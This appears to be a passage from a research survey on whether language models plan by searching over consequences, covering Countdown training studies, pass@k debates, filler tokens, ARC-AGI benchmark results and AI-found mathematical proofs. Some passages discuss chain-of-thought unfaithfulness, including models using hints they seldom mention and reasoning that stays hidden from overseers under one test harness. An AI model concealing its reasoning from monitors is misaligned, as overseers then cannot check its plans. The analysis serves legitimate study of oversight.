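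Training can only favour what a model already does sometimes. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 30 from 4, 6 and 9 by calculating 4 × 9 − 6. After training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text.

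| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | 4 × 6 + 9 is 33, not 30 |
| Backtracking | That is too high, so start again with 4 × 9 |
| Setting subgoals | First get close to 30 with two of the numbers |
| Working backwards | 30 + 6 is 36, so make 36 from 4 and 9 |

Qwen showed these habits before training, but Llama rarely did. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of examples that contained the habits, it improved at least as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked about as well, as long as they showed the habits. During reinforcement learning, Llama then used verification and backtracking more, and subgoals and working backwards less, presumably because the latter two helped less in Countdown.

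The habits therefore came from text, either the human writing that models first train on or examples chosen by researchers. Reinforcement learning then selected the habits that earned reward. This supports part of the safety argument, since rewarding only results strengthened something that looks like search. But Countdown requires searching only over answers, not over the outcomes of actions.

### Does the training add new solutions?

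Also in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches models to solve anything new. They compared models before and after this training using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts.

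Suppose, for example, that training makes a model much better at six of ten problems but stops it from ever solving the other four.

| | Chance of success per attempt | Solved, 1 attempt | Solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% on all ten problems | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 80% on six, 0% on four | 48% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of things it tries. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by copying a stronger model's written reasoning.

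One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a numerical answer by luck. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found sound reasoning for most of them, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely. In reply, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if another language model judged both its reasoning and its answer to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on competition mathematics however many attempts each model had.

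A group at Nvidia argued that the training in earlier comparisons had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts the original had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the advantage shrank or vanished when both models had many attempts. The original model had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one.

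Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. The original model may be able to write every step of a long proof, but if each of 50 steps has a 50% chance of being right, the whole proof will appear about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If each chance rose to 99%, the proof would appear in about 60% of attempts. Calling this "making existing solutions likelier" is accurate, but in practice nobody could have obtained the proof by sampling the original model.

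Resolving the dispute would not settle whether trained models search. If Yue and colleagues are right, training does in advance some of the trial and selection that would take the original model hundreds of attempts, much as AlphaZero's network learns from the results of tree search. The trained model may still backtrack in its text on every problem. But the limits they describe would matter for unfamiliar problems, where the original model may produce no good attempts for training to select.

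### More computation or a real search?

Written reasoning gives a model more computation as well as a place to search, so a gain in accuracy alone is not evidence of search. The extra text allows more sequential steps. It also allows more parallel computation, because each token has its own activations in every layer.

Researchers can give a model more room for parallel computation without written reasoning by adding meaningless *filler*, such as a row of dots. Early language models did not benefit from filler, but recent ones do. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler helps only if the model already has some ability at the task, and the wrong filler, such as animal names, can ruin its performance.

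In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They could read intermediate values from the model's activity over the dots. When they copied this activity from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The activity therefore carried information about the problem and didn't just trigger extra effort.

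Filler and written reasoning worked differently, however. Over the dots, the intermediate values appeared through the layers in the same order as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Gandhi and colleagues also tested filler by preparing Llama with examples that were as long as the useful ones but full of placeholders. Llama then did about as poorly as it did without preparation, so the gains in Countdown depended on the habits and not just on the length of the examples.

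The written reasoning also may not describe the process that produces the answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models relied on a hint in the question, but the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. They also cite an argument that hard tasks are different, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing must do some of the reasoning in the text, where it is difficult to hide. This argument applies to fewer tasks as models become able to solve longer ones without writing.

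*Ceiling of a Task* tests whether a model's answer depends on the content of its written reasoning. It lets the model finish reasoning, then replaces the text with filler of the same length, shuffles its tokens or cuts part of it off, and checks the model's answer. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need what it wrote. These tests can't distinguish a search from a long calculation, though, because both depend on the content.

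A revaluation test could show whether a model is choosing by the results it has written down. In Raschka's example, an experimenter could wait until the model has rejected 5 and 5, then change the required product from 21 to 25. A model that is choosing by recorded results should go back to the option it rejected. The experimenter could also check the model's internal activity for signs that it had settled on an answer before it wrote down any alternatives, in which case the written search would not have determined the answer. A test closer to the safety argument would use actions. An agent might write that one command will finish its task and another will delete its files. If the experimenter swaps the two predictions and the agent's choice does not change, the agent is not choosing by its written forecasts.

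## ARC-AGI: what search and adaptation at test time added

Developers can raise a model's score on almost any fixed test by training it on similar problems, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well the model handles new ones. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made this point in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. His first attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that each follow a different rule. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests on it, has added two harder versions.

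ARC-AGI puzzles use only basic ideas, such as symmetry, counting and the fact that objects hold together, but each puzzle's rule is new to the solver. Stored answers should therefore be of little use, and a system has to do much of its work at *test time*, when it sees the puzzle. It may search, take notes or retrain itself. These are all forms of *test-time adaptation*, which means any change a system makes to itself or its working state for the task at hand. Premise 4 of the safety argument implies that, of these methods, only search over consequences should work.

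### One puzzle and two possible rules

Here is a small ARC-style puzzle. Slashes separate the rows of each grid, 0 is black, 2 is red and 3 is green.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 200 / 020 / 000 | 003 / 030 / 000 |
| Example 2 | 220 / 000 / 000 | 033 / 000 / 000 |
| Test | 000 / 200 / 220 | ? |

In example 1 the red squares turn green and the pattern moves. A left-to-right flip would explain the movement, but so would a quarter turn clockwise. Example 2 rules out the turn, which would have put the green squares one above the other on the right. The rule is to flip and recolour, so the answer is 000 / 003 / 033.

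Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 × 30 squares in ten colours, usually with two to four examples, and an answer counts only if every square is right. But the solver still searches over possible rules, not over the outcomes of actions.

### Trying every short program

A computer can solve the small puzzle by brute force. Suppose it has four operations: flip left to right, flip top to bottom, turn a quarter turn clockwise, and change red to green. These make 20 programs of one or two steps. Four of them fit example 1, and two of those also fit example 2. Those two programs use the same operations in a different order.

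Searching over programs is difficult because the number of candidates grows rapidly with program length. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, there are 100 million four-step programs, and many ARC rules need more steps than that. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, searched over programs built from hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

The method still solves some puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for programs by varying its best candidates, prefers short ones, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. The preference for short programs matters because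 a program that just lists the example outputs would fit every example but couldn't solve the test grid.

### Letting a language model write the programs

A language model can replace the hand-written operations with its own guesses. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and asked the model to revise promising programs that failed. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles. In the small puzzle, a model might first write a program that turns the grid and recolours it. The program passes example 1 but fails example 2, and the model can compare its output with the correct grid to see what to change.

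*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls such a cycle a *refinement loop*, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one task using a feedback signal. The candidates can be programs or instructions in English. Jeremy Berman first evolved Python functions, then switched to English instructions, which the model tests by following them on the examples. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that he scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with the model Grok 4.

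*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a December 2026 contest entry that uses this approach. Several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, running offline on four modest graphics processors. Frieder doesn't attribute the score to any one ingredient.

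### Training on the puzzle itself

Another approach, *test-time training*, changes the network by training it on the puzzle's own examples. The system hides the output of one example, shows the network the rest and trains it to predict the hidden output. Two examples give only two exercises, but the system can make more by rotating or reflecting all the grids together and by swapping colours. With eight orientations and 20 colour schemes, the two exercises become 320.

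The changed exercises can have different rules. If we give every grid in the small puzzle a quarter turn, the rule becomes a flip from top to bottom. So the network has to get better at inferring rules of this kind from examples, because learning one answer isn't enough. It then answers the test question, and the system usually discards the changes to the network before the next puzzle.

Test-time training did much to raise scores in 2024. The best result on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest, according to ARC Prize (2024). The top-scoring team did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training.

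This case is awkward for the safety argument. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step towards values that reproduce the examples. This can be called a search over hypotheses, with each setting of the weights as a candidate rule. But the system never lists possible actions and predicts their consequences, and after training it can answer without comparing options. It acquired new responses to solve a puzzle that its stored ones could not handle, so premise 4 is false for puzzles of this sort.

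The method is limited because it needs examples with known answers. An ARC puzzle comes with a few, but a laboratory trying to cure a cancer has no worked examples of the cure.

### Small networks trained from scratch

Some systems learn only from ARC puzzles, without the large amounts of text used to train a language model. One of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model. It keeps a draft of the output grid and a set of internal numbers, updates the numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft and repeats the process. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* lists its score on ARC-AGI-1 as 45%.

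CompressARC trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle, using no other data. It looks for the shortest description of all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, on the theory that the correct answer allows the shortest description. ARC Prize reports scores of roughly 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Training took place at test time on the example pairs from all the puzzles, including the test puzzles, with only the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own set of learned numbers, which could store what was particular to its rule. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

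These results are evidence that success on ARC-AGI doesn't depend on training on most of the internet, but they don't show that the puzzles were very different from what the networks were trained on. Vakde observes that every concept the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles need also occurs in the training puzzles. A solver that has learned "flip" from one puzzle and "recolour" from another still has to detect that a new puzzle combines them, but such a puzzle is only modestly novel.

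### Long written reasoning

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length in text before answering, outscored all the contest entries on ARC-AGI-1. It scored 76% at a lower compute setting and 88% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o, which answered without such reasoning, had scored about 5%.

Most of the extra computing at the higher setting went on repeated attempts, about a thousand per puzzle instead of six. So o3's result combined long reasoning within each attempt with selection among attempts, and the selection added 12 percentage points but took vastly more computing. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so the rest of its advantage over GPT-4o didn't come entirely from reasoning.

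Later models have superseded these figures. The table lists the main results, with the latest model scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and the 2026 contest score from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Contest entries, unlike commercial models, have to run offline on limited hardware, so the rows form two separate series.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner, program search | About 20% | – |
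| Late 2024 | Contest winner, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, lower and higher computing | 76% and 88% | – |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | – | 91.25% |

### Practice and knowledge

Nearly every system in the table used search or adaptation, but the systems' prior knowledge improved at the same time, so the rise may not be due to search and adaptation alone.

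Some of this knowledge comes from practice puzzles. Contestants have long written programs that generate thousands of new ARC-style puzzles, and the winner of the 2025 contest relied heavily on such synthetic data. A system that has practised on 100,000 invented puzzles is less likely to meet a rule unlike any it has seen. Its skill should therefore count for less on Chollet's original measure, which adjusts for experience, but contest scores are not adjusted this way.

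Language models may also have seen the real puzzles. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns them, even though the prompt didn't mention ARC. This suggests that ARC material was common in its training data. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on what their knowledge covered. That judgement predates the models at the top of the table, but the confound remains.

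Part of the contest's jump from 24% to 91% in a year also came from better starting models. In ARC Prize's tests in August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Frieder's system used a larger model from the same family. An entrant could have expected a large gain from changing only the underlying model.

Adaptation at test time still matters. Even the systems with the most knowledge write, run and revise programs, or reason at length, instead of answering directly. But a refinement loop gets further when its first guess is good, just as a chess player's search gets further when recognition supplies good moves. The scores alone don't separate the contribution of refinement from that of the knowledge behind the first guess.

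### The same puzzles without reasoning

Removing written reasoning is a better way to isolate its contribution. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes versions of the ARC puzzles that require a one-token answer, with no reasoning beforehand.

| Short-answer version, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |

With reasoning, GPT-6 scored 98.5% on the official ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. We can't measure how much reasoning adds by subtracting the scores without reasoning from these, because producing a single token is easier than producing a complete grid. The comparison between the two models is still valid. Within about half a year, a puzzle set that had been almost impossible without written reasoning became one that a model could get right more often than not.

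This result suggests that ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't require an explicit search through written hypotheses. Astra may test several hypotheses in parallel within its layers, as the Leela chess network seems to assess several moves. It may also have learned, from extensive practice, to recognise most kinds of rule immediately. In that case, the puzzles would be familiar to Astra rather than novel, even though the puzzles themselves hadn't changed.

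### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 give the solver all its evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes the solver find evidence by acting. It consists of small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the design, stresses that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of up to 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours, and can make four directional moves, use a couple of actions whose effect differs from game to game, and click on any square. Early levels introduce one mechanism at a time, and later ones combine them.

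Such a game calls for both kinds of search. A player has to form hypotheses about what the coloured shapes are and which actions move them, guess the goal, and then plan a series of actions to reach it. The same move can both make progress and test a hypothesis.

The scoring discourages careless experiments. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), if typical human players need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit of 1.15. Later levels carry more weight.

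| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |

The agent's score for the game is (0.25 + 2 + 0.75)/6, or 50%, even though it finished every level. Thinking between moves doesn't count against it, so an agent that can work out where a move leads has a large advantage over one that has to try it. This makes ARC-AGI-3 a closer match to the safety argument than the earlier puzzles. But because the test was built to reward planning, we shouldn't be surprised if planners score well.

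### Two ways of running the test

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the model each frame and passes its moves to the game. ARC Prize uses two. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's private reasoning also carries over from one move to the next, and the developer's own software condenses it when it grows too long. Because the two harnesses measure different things, a model's score in one isn't comparable to a rival's score in the other.

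*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in ARC Prize's official set-up was 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led by December with 81.2%.

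With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. Reports that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months therefore combine the first score from one series with the last score from another, though progress was extremely fast in either case.

An OpenAI experiment on memory had prompted the change. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Part of the model's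 apparent inability to plan was therefore due to forgetting its plans.

Chollet told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that different settings for different companies raise a "potential parity issue", but he could accept this if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The settings also differ in how much oversight they allow, since anyone can check the notes in the Standard harness for a plan, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

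### What the effort settings can tell us

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. These are the figures for the Standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

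From the "low" setting upwards, scores rose with more reasoning, which is good evidence that computation at test time helps in unfamiliar games. The run with the most reasoning also cost the least, probably because Astra wasted fewer moves.

The "none" setting doesn't fit the pattern. Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at "low" here, and it scored 96.7% at "none" with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize does not say what "none" switches off, so the 96.7% is not evidence for or against search until someone establishes what Astra does at that setting. Astra could still write notes, and "none" was the most expensive setting in both harnesses, which suggests the model was doing a lot of work. The name of a setting also doesn't reliably show how much the model reasons. In the short-answer experiments on Astra's filler text, the model produced no hidden reasoning even with the effort set to "low".

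### Notes and home-made planners

Astra's visible notes amount to a written world model and plans that depend on it. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. One note from a game about adjustable arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the arms of colours 8 and 10. Other notes list which square of the screen works which control, or the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces.

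ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Across the games, it built its own search algorithms and planners. This is explicit search over consequences, and Astra did it although its users had not told it the rules or how to discover them.

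Zeng and colleagues' Schema system makes this procedure compulsory. The agent has to write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has observed, and plan inside it before moving. Schema scored about 99% on the 25 public games after the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result for each.

However, a system can build a planner it doesn't need. Rodionov (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* by giving agents successively stricter instructions. Every agent could use Python, but only some had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The scores are for GPT-5.5 on the public games, at two levels of reasoning effort.

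| What the agent had to do | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a description of the rules in words | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Also maintain a program that simulates the game | 51.2 | 69.7 |
| Also simplify the program at intervals | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| Also check it exactly against past observations | 65.6 | 74.8 |

The agent did slightly worse when it had to maintain a simulator, unless it also had to simplify and check the simulator. A stronger model or a higher effort setting often made more difference than any of these instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that kept only a description in words completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

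Rodionov's experiment shows that a permanent simulator is not necessary, at least on games that were public before GPT-5.6 came out and that it may have seen in training. But a written description of the rules is also a world model. An agent that has written "the block slides until it hits a wall" can predict where the block will stop without running any code, and it could also have written a short program when needed. The experiment removed one way of storing the world model, but it did not prevent the agent from searching over consequences.

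### Seeing, planning and trying

Banwait argues that the hard part of these games is seeing what is on the screen. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms.

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The screen as a grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture of the screen | 12–24 |
| The picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with permission to write search programs | 6 |

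People need about ten actions. On a later level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions once Banwait told it what each object did. He concludes that the model could already plan, but that wrong beliefs about the scene had kept its planning from working. Each row comes from a single trial, so this evidence is only suggestive. It agrees with what Hamrick and colleagues found in MuZero, where search added little when the estimates that guided it were poor. But the last row suggests that search also matters, because being able to search in code still halved the number of actions.

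The small number of moves leading models make may be the best evidence that they forecast the results of those moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent that relied on real trials, as Campbell's theory allows, would have used far more. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

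Familiarity with a type of game could make a player just as efficient. A maze with patrolling guards is new in its details, but any model trained on the internet has read about that type of game thousands of times. A player who recognises the type can skip most of the experiments and may know roughly what to do without working through the alternatives. Familiarity can also mislead. According to Rodionov, ARC Prize's review of 160 games played by two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found cases in which an agent treated an unfamiliar game as a well-known one and applied the wrong ideas.

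Pure recognition is less likely to fully explain results in the contest for offline systems, where the games are hidden and the models are smaller. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, tests hypotheses about the rules with short bursts of action. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files for later use. The system does not train its weights on the test games, so it has to keep what it learns about their rules in its working text and those files.

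ARC-AGI-3 also suits planners better than most real-life tasks do. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so an agent that has found the rules can perfectly predict the results of any number of moves, which is rarely possible in laboratory work. The games also don't require an idea that nobody has had before, since people with no training can finish all of them. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

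## New proofs and research done by AI systems

People with no training can finish the ARC-AGI-3 games, but an open problem in mathematics is one that nobody has solved. A solver therefore can't retrieve the proof, though it may retrieve many of the pieces. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open problems. What we can learn about search from these results depends on how much the companies have published about how their systems reached them.

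### From formal search to ordinary language

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, clearly searches. It applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AlphaProof's equivalent of a board position is a list of statements it still has to prove, such as "n² + n is even for every whole number n". Its equivalent of a move is a *tactic*, an instruction that changes the list.

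| Tactic | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| Rewrite n² + n as n(n + 1) | That n(n + 1) is even |
| Treat even n and odd n separately | Two smaller statements |
| Assume that n is even | Nothing changes, because Lean rejects the step |

In AlphaProof, a network proposes tactics and estimates how far each resulting proof state is from a complete proof, and a tree search uses both to decide which partial proof to extend. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the problem and trained on them before trying again, a form of test-time training. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them.

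Although AlphaProof goes through every step of a search over consequences, it is searching over answers, because the "world" it predicts is only a list of statements and Lean computes each change to the list exactly.

An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad by writing in ordinary language. Scientific American reports that it worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did. A member of the Lean community (2025) remarked that Lean had been the only way to do well the year before. A tree search over checked steps was therefore not necessary, though it had looked so in 2024. If the model searched, it did so in its written reasoning, where models can try an approach and abandon it, or inside its forward passes.

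### One prompt and three hours

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solutions, and whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The tokens used to find all the solutions cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the proofs into Lean. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each solution, but did not say in its announcement how many attempts had failed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

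In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

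Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a 60-page paper takes about 60,000 tokens, the model produced about 17 to 330 times as much text as the paper required, so it clearly did not write out a stored proof. The extra text could be rejected approaches, but it could also be long calculations, checking and redrafting.

The October results support premise 1 of the safety argument, at least for mathematics. If a prompt contained only the statement to prove, people specified an outcome and the model found the steps. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 problems, so we can't tell how much guidance the model received on the rest. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts, which can easily omit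 failed attempts.

The low success rate fits both views of how the model works. A model that merely combined known techniques well would fail on the 3,600 or so problems that such combinations don't solve, and a model that searched would fail wherever the search ran out of time. The kinds of result are a little more informative. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying one object after another. Most of the others are general proofs, which require an argument that covers every case.

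The model also made mistakes that it failed to catch. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used far more computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth flow breaks down, in finite time. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how it found the proof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proposed solution after 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. If all the agents ran throughout,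 they worked for a combined total of about 100 years before proposing the solution.

Different groups of agents explored different variants of the problem. One group obtained a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and the system fed that result back into the search. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed insights between groups. The system as a whole was doing search by any definition, since it generated alternatives in parallel, tested them and used partial successes to decide where to look next. A person or the system also had to judge which variants should get more agents, and that judgement is closer to planning than checking a single proof is.

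Shepherd also reports a dispute over credit, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether private Codex sessions that he and Levent Alpöge had held informed OpenAI's work. The 88 hours cover the whole search only if the agents chose their approach themselves. If people had already identified a promising approach, the figure leaves out the work of ruling out most of the alternatives.

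### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, gave Claude the problem and guided its investigation. Anthropic says that Claude didn't prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function along the way. Claude was sceptical of the result at first and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification.

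Anthropic published an annotated record of one of the agents involved. A main session assigned work to sub-agents, some of which checked the others' proofs. The agent kept its notes and draft proofs in files. Anthropic says the record omits the model's private reasoning and shows only how long each silent interval lasted. A reader can therefore see which ideas the model wrote down, but not how many it considered and dropped without writing them down.

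Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an account of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. According to that account, Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that already worked in a much simpler setting, then found a suitable setting closer to the real problem, and Claude supplied most of the surprising steps near the end.

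Alpöge describes one of those steps. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts how many times a polynomial vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. The new proof imitates repeated vanishing with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X to handle primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "what else could it be?"

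Claude could have found √X by trying several lengths and working out where each one failed. It could also have guessed, because √X is roughly the size of the error that the hypothesis allows in the count of primes, and so comes up throughout the subject. The suggestion alone doesn't show which it did. The direction, however, was chosen by a person. Alpöge's judgement ruled out most of the possibilities in advance, as AlphaZero's network does for its tree search.

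*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers within a day. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Until somebody knows why, experts can say little about how original most of the proof's steps are.

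### New ideas or known ones

Experts have commented on the ideas behind some other results. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to find. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She said the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information with redundancy) using a "crazy recursive construction". She still thought there might be a proof that used a more natural code. Aaronson also mentions a faster method of multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

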